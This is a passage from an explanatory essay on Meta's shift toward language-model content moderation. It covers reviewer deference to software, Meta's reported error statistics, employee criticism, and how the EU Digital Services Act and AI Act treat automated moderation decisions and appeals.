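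The experiments on moral and legal advice suggest this is a real danger, because people often moved towards an AI's opinion even when they trusted human advisers more. But the participants were members of the public, and professional moderators may behave differently. In Barnoy's study, AOL's moderators allowed fewer comments than the site's AI had, so they were willing to overrule it, though ten comments are too few to show how often. The moderator who upheld the removal of the Kenyan comment may have deferred to the software or reached the same decision independently.

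A reviewer who usually defers to the software will correct few of its mistakes. Suppose the software gets 20 of 100 doubtful posts wrong. A reviewer who judges every post for herself and is right 85% of the time will correct 17 of those mistakes but overturn 12 of the 80 correct verdicts, leaving 15 wrong decisions. If she judges only one post in ten for herself and approves the software's verdict on the rest, an average of 19.5 decisions will be wrong. That is almost as many as with no review, even though a person has approved all 100 decisions in both cases.

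A platform cannot tell whether reviewers are paying attention from how often they overturn the software. If they reverse 2% of its decisions, the software may be excellent or the reviewers may not be paying attention. The platform could find out by having reviewers judge some posts before they see the software's verdict, or by slipping in posts with verdicts it knows to be wrong. The second test works only for clear cases, since a verdict cannot be known to be wrong when there is no agreed answer.

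Deference can also contaminate training data. If reviewers approve a classifier's mistakes and a developer trains a new model on the reviewers' decisions, the new model will learn those mistakes as if they were independent human judgements.

### Meta gives more of the work to language models

In May 2025, Meta reported that language models were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas", according to the US radio station WYSU (2025). In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would introduce more advanced AI systems across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) described these systems as built on large language models.

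Meta promised to deploy each new system only after it had consistently outperformed the existing methods. It said the new systems could adapt to regional slang and code words and worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the old ones covered about 80 languages. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says people will still write the policies, train and evaluate the models, and make the final decision when a user appeals against losing an account.

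Meta published impressive early results, but none was about hate speech. One system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Another found twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. User reports about impersonation of the most affected celebrities fell by more than 80%. Whether an account is impersonating an actor is a question of fact, so success at detecting impersonation is weak evidence that a system can judge an ambiguous insult.

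The Oversight Board's leaders gave the plan a qualified welcome in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues). They thought it could reduce wrongful removals, improve moderation in neglected languages and spare reviewers from the worst material. But they warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and urged Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

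In June, the *Financial Times* reported that the change was already well advanced. According to heise online's summary, *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, language models had taken over half of the review requests that people used to handle, and Meta planned for AI to do nine out of ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026. The summary does not name those types, so hate speech may not be among them. The newspaper's sources said the main purpose was to help pay for Meta's enormous investments in AI, which Meta denied.

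Meta had trained the models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals. It had been using Google's Gemini, but had told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Some insiders thought the company was moving too fast and lacked adequate measures of the models' performance. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that one insider complained the models still removed harmless posts or quietly reduced their visibility.

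*Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees made similar objections when they spoke to the *Guardian* in November. They described "skeleton teams", some with only half their former staff, and AI systems that missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English. One employee had tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found they no longer existed. Another said that even people who knew someone at Meta now found it much harder to reach anyone who could help with a complicated case.

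Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. These figures cover only the incidents the group managed to document, and they do not prove that the decisions were wrong or that AI made them. Of 296 cases in which users reportedly appealed, the group could document a response in 98.

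### Thirteen percent fewer mistakes

Meta answered the employees with a statistic it had already given in June. It told the *Guardian* that, on average, its newer systems "make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content". They also found 10% more actual violations. Infobae points out that the available accounts do not explain how Meta ran the tests, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included.

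If a mistake means a wrongful removal, the improvement is useful but modest. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of all its enforcement at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Suppose human reviewers had a precision of 91%, making 910 correct removals and 90 wrong ones in every 1,000. With 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations found, the new systems would make 1,001 correct removals and about 78 wrong ones, raising precision to about 93%.

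A moderation record can look very different depending on the denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter of 2025. Because the vast majority of posts were never candidates for removal, that figure is compatible with a precision of about 91%, meaning that about 9% of enforcement actions were wrong. Someone whose post Meta has deleted will care more about the 9%.

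An average can also hide a decline in the hardest category. If people judge 900 scams and 100 hate speech cases and get 10% of each wrong, they make 90 mistakes on scams and 10 on hate speech. A model that makes 20% fewer mistakes on scams but 50% more on hate speech would make 72 and 15. Its total of 87 is 13% lower than theirs, although it is considerably worse at judging hate speech. Nothing suggests that Meta's results look like this, but separate figures for each policy and language could rule it out.

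Meta and its employees could both be right. If the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes per decision but make twice as many decisions, total mistakes will rise by 74%. With fewer staff to hear complaints, users could find the service worse even though each decision is more likely to be correct.

Meta's own staff appear to have set the correct answers. The company tests new systems by comparing their decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers". For its general measure of precision, people label a sample of posts as violating or not violating, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025). Two people may check the same post, and a third breaks the tie if they disagree. Meta has not said whether it used the same procedure to produce the 13% figure. If it did, a post that divided the labellers two to one counts as having one correct answer, as it would in a training set built by majority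 vote.

Prevalence estimates can change when reviewers label posts differently, even if users' behaviour stays the same. In late 2025, the estimated prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in reviewers' training and procedures, which affected how they labelled the samples. Meta has also begun using AI to help measure how common violations are. If similar models both remove posts and measure what remains, an insult that they all misread could be missing from both the removal and the prevalence figures.

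"Mistake" therefore most likely means a departure from Meta's policy as its experts read it. That is a reasonable standard for checking whether a system follows instructions, and a system that makes fewer such mistakes than contractors do is better at following them. But an expert who relied on Meta's outdated slur list would have marked the removal of the Kenyan comment as correct, so it would not have counted as a mistake in the test.

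### What European law requires

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) lets software make the first decision about a post. Its rules mainly cover what a platform must tell the user and what happens if the user objects.

Article 17 requires a platform that removes or restricts a post to give the author a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the law or platform rule that the post broke, and how to challenge the decision. It must also disclose any use of automation, including whether software found the post. A notice with no more detail than that a post "violated our standards" would not meet these requirements.

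Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. This right extends to people who reported a post that the platform then left up, so the target of an insult can complain as well as its author. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make those decisions solely by automated means.

The wording does not specify how much a person has to do. It apparently allows software to prepare a decision for someone to approve, which makes deference to the software a legal problem as well as a practical one. If a reviewer approves every recommendation without reading the complaint, the decisions may still be effectively automated.

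Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. Users pay little or nothing. The platform must engage in good faith but does not have to follow the decision, and either side can still go to court. Small companies are generally exempt from the duties on complaints and outside disputes, but not from the duty to give reasons.

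Meta could therefore lawfully pass 90% of its initial reviews to language models in the EU, but could not do the same with complaints. Its public promise of a human final decision is narrower than the EU requirement, since it mentions appeals about disabled accounts but not about individual posts. In practice, human reviewers usually handle users' appeals, according to World Journal's *Meta加速AI取代人工審查 年省數十億美元抵銷龐大AI支出*.

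The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 adds little here, because its duty of human oversight does not normally cover systems that only moderate posts. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively, override its output and stay alert to automation bias, but it applies only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses in areas such as recruitment, policing and the courts, but does not include social media moderation.

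The list does include some AI used in alternative dispute resolution, but an independent body that used AI to decide moderation disputes would probably not have to meet the duty. The Act's preamble limits this entry to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties, and these bodies' decisions are not binding.

The EU's Digital Services Act also did not help the Kenyan commenter, because it protects users in the EU. Users elsewhere may have only the appeals that a platform chooses to offer. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) reports more than 750 public comments, largely from users who did not understand why Meta had disabled their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many said that software seemed to have both made the decision and rejected their appeal. People with a grievance are more likely to comment, so the comments do not show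 how common the problem is.

The Oversight Board called for detailed reasons, a chance for users to explain their appeals in writing, and priority for human review in borderline cases. Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review* recommends that people who know the local culture review cases involving activists and journalists. Neither body can compel Meta to adopt these general proposals.

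### Accountability, changing norms and speed

Even where the law allows full automation, there are reasons to keep people involved. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* argues that language models should only assist people or supplement their deliberations, because the models cannot take responsibility for their decisions. This practical version of the argument from standing leaves room for software to handle clear cases, but it requires someone who can explain and reverse a disputed decision. The employees' account suggests that such people are becoming harder to find at Meta.

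The paper also treats moderation as a way for a community to work out its norms. Volunteer moderators discuss difficult posts, revise their guidelines and learn from the discussion. If a model takes over, they may lose that knowledge and start to rewrite the rules in whatever form the model follows best. Instructions from the model's developer also take priority over a platform's prompt. Meta can avoid depending on another company by using its own model, but a small forum usually can't.

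This argument applies best to communities that deliberate about their norms. A contractor who must follow a slur list has no say in the norm, so users lose less when software replaces her, although the company loses someone who might have noticed that the list was out of date.

The paper also argues that models can only look backward, because they learn from past language. That seems too strong. A model can apply a new definition the day someone writes it and take account of a thread it has never seen. It may also detect from recent posts that people are using a word differently. But it cannot decide for the community whether the new use is acceptable. Human reviewers can be out of date too, as Meta's handling of "tugeges" showed.

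Speed is a strong argument for using machines, especially for people under attack. In the case about the disabled account, the user had posted images of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta did not review these threats promptly and acted only after she complained through employees she knew. The Board said the delay had exposed her to "intolerable risk". A system that caught such images within minutes would have protected her better than a careful review weeks later, and she would not have needed to know anyone at Meta.

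Machines can also be more consistent than a large workforce with high turnover, although models sometimes change their verdict when only the wording of the instructions changes. A company can test the same model on thousands of posts overnight, which it cannot do with its moderators. But a consistent system also repeats any misreading everywhere, so users need an appeal that can correct the misreading as well as restore the post.

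Automation can also spare moderators from harm. They watch killings and the abuse of children, often for low pay, and Harrison Dupré notes that Meta's long-standing contractor in Africa has been called a "sweatshop" over its treatment of staff. This is a strong reason to let software handle graphic videos. It also applies to hate speech, since reading abuse of their own group all day can distress moderators, and software can remove much of the most obvious abuse before anyone reads it. The argument is much weaker for a comment like the one about "tugeges", which would do a moderator little harm to read.
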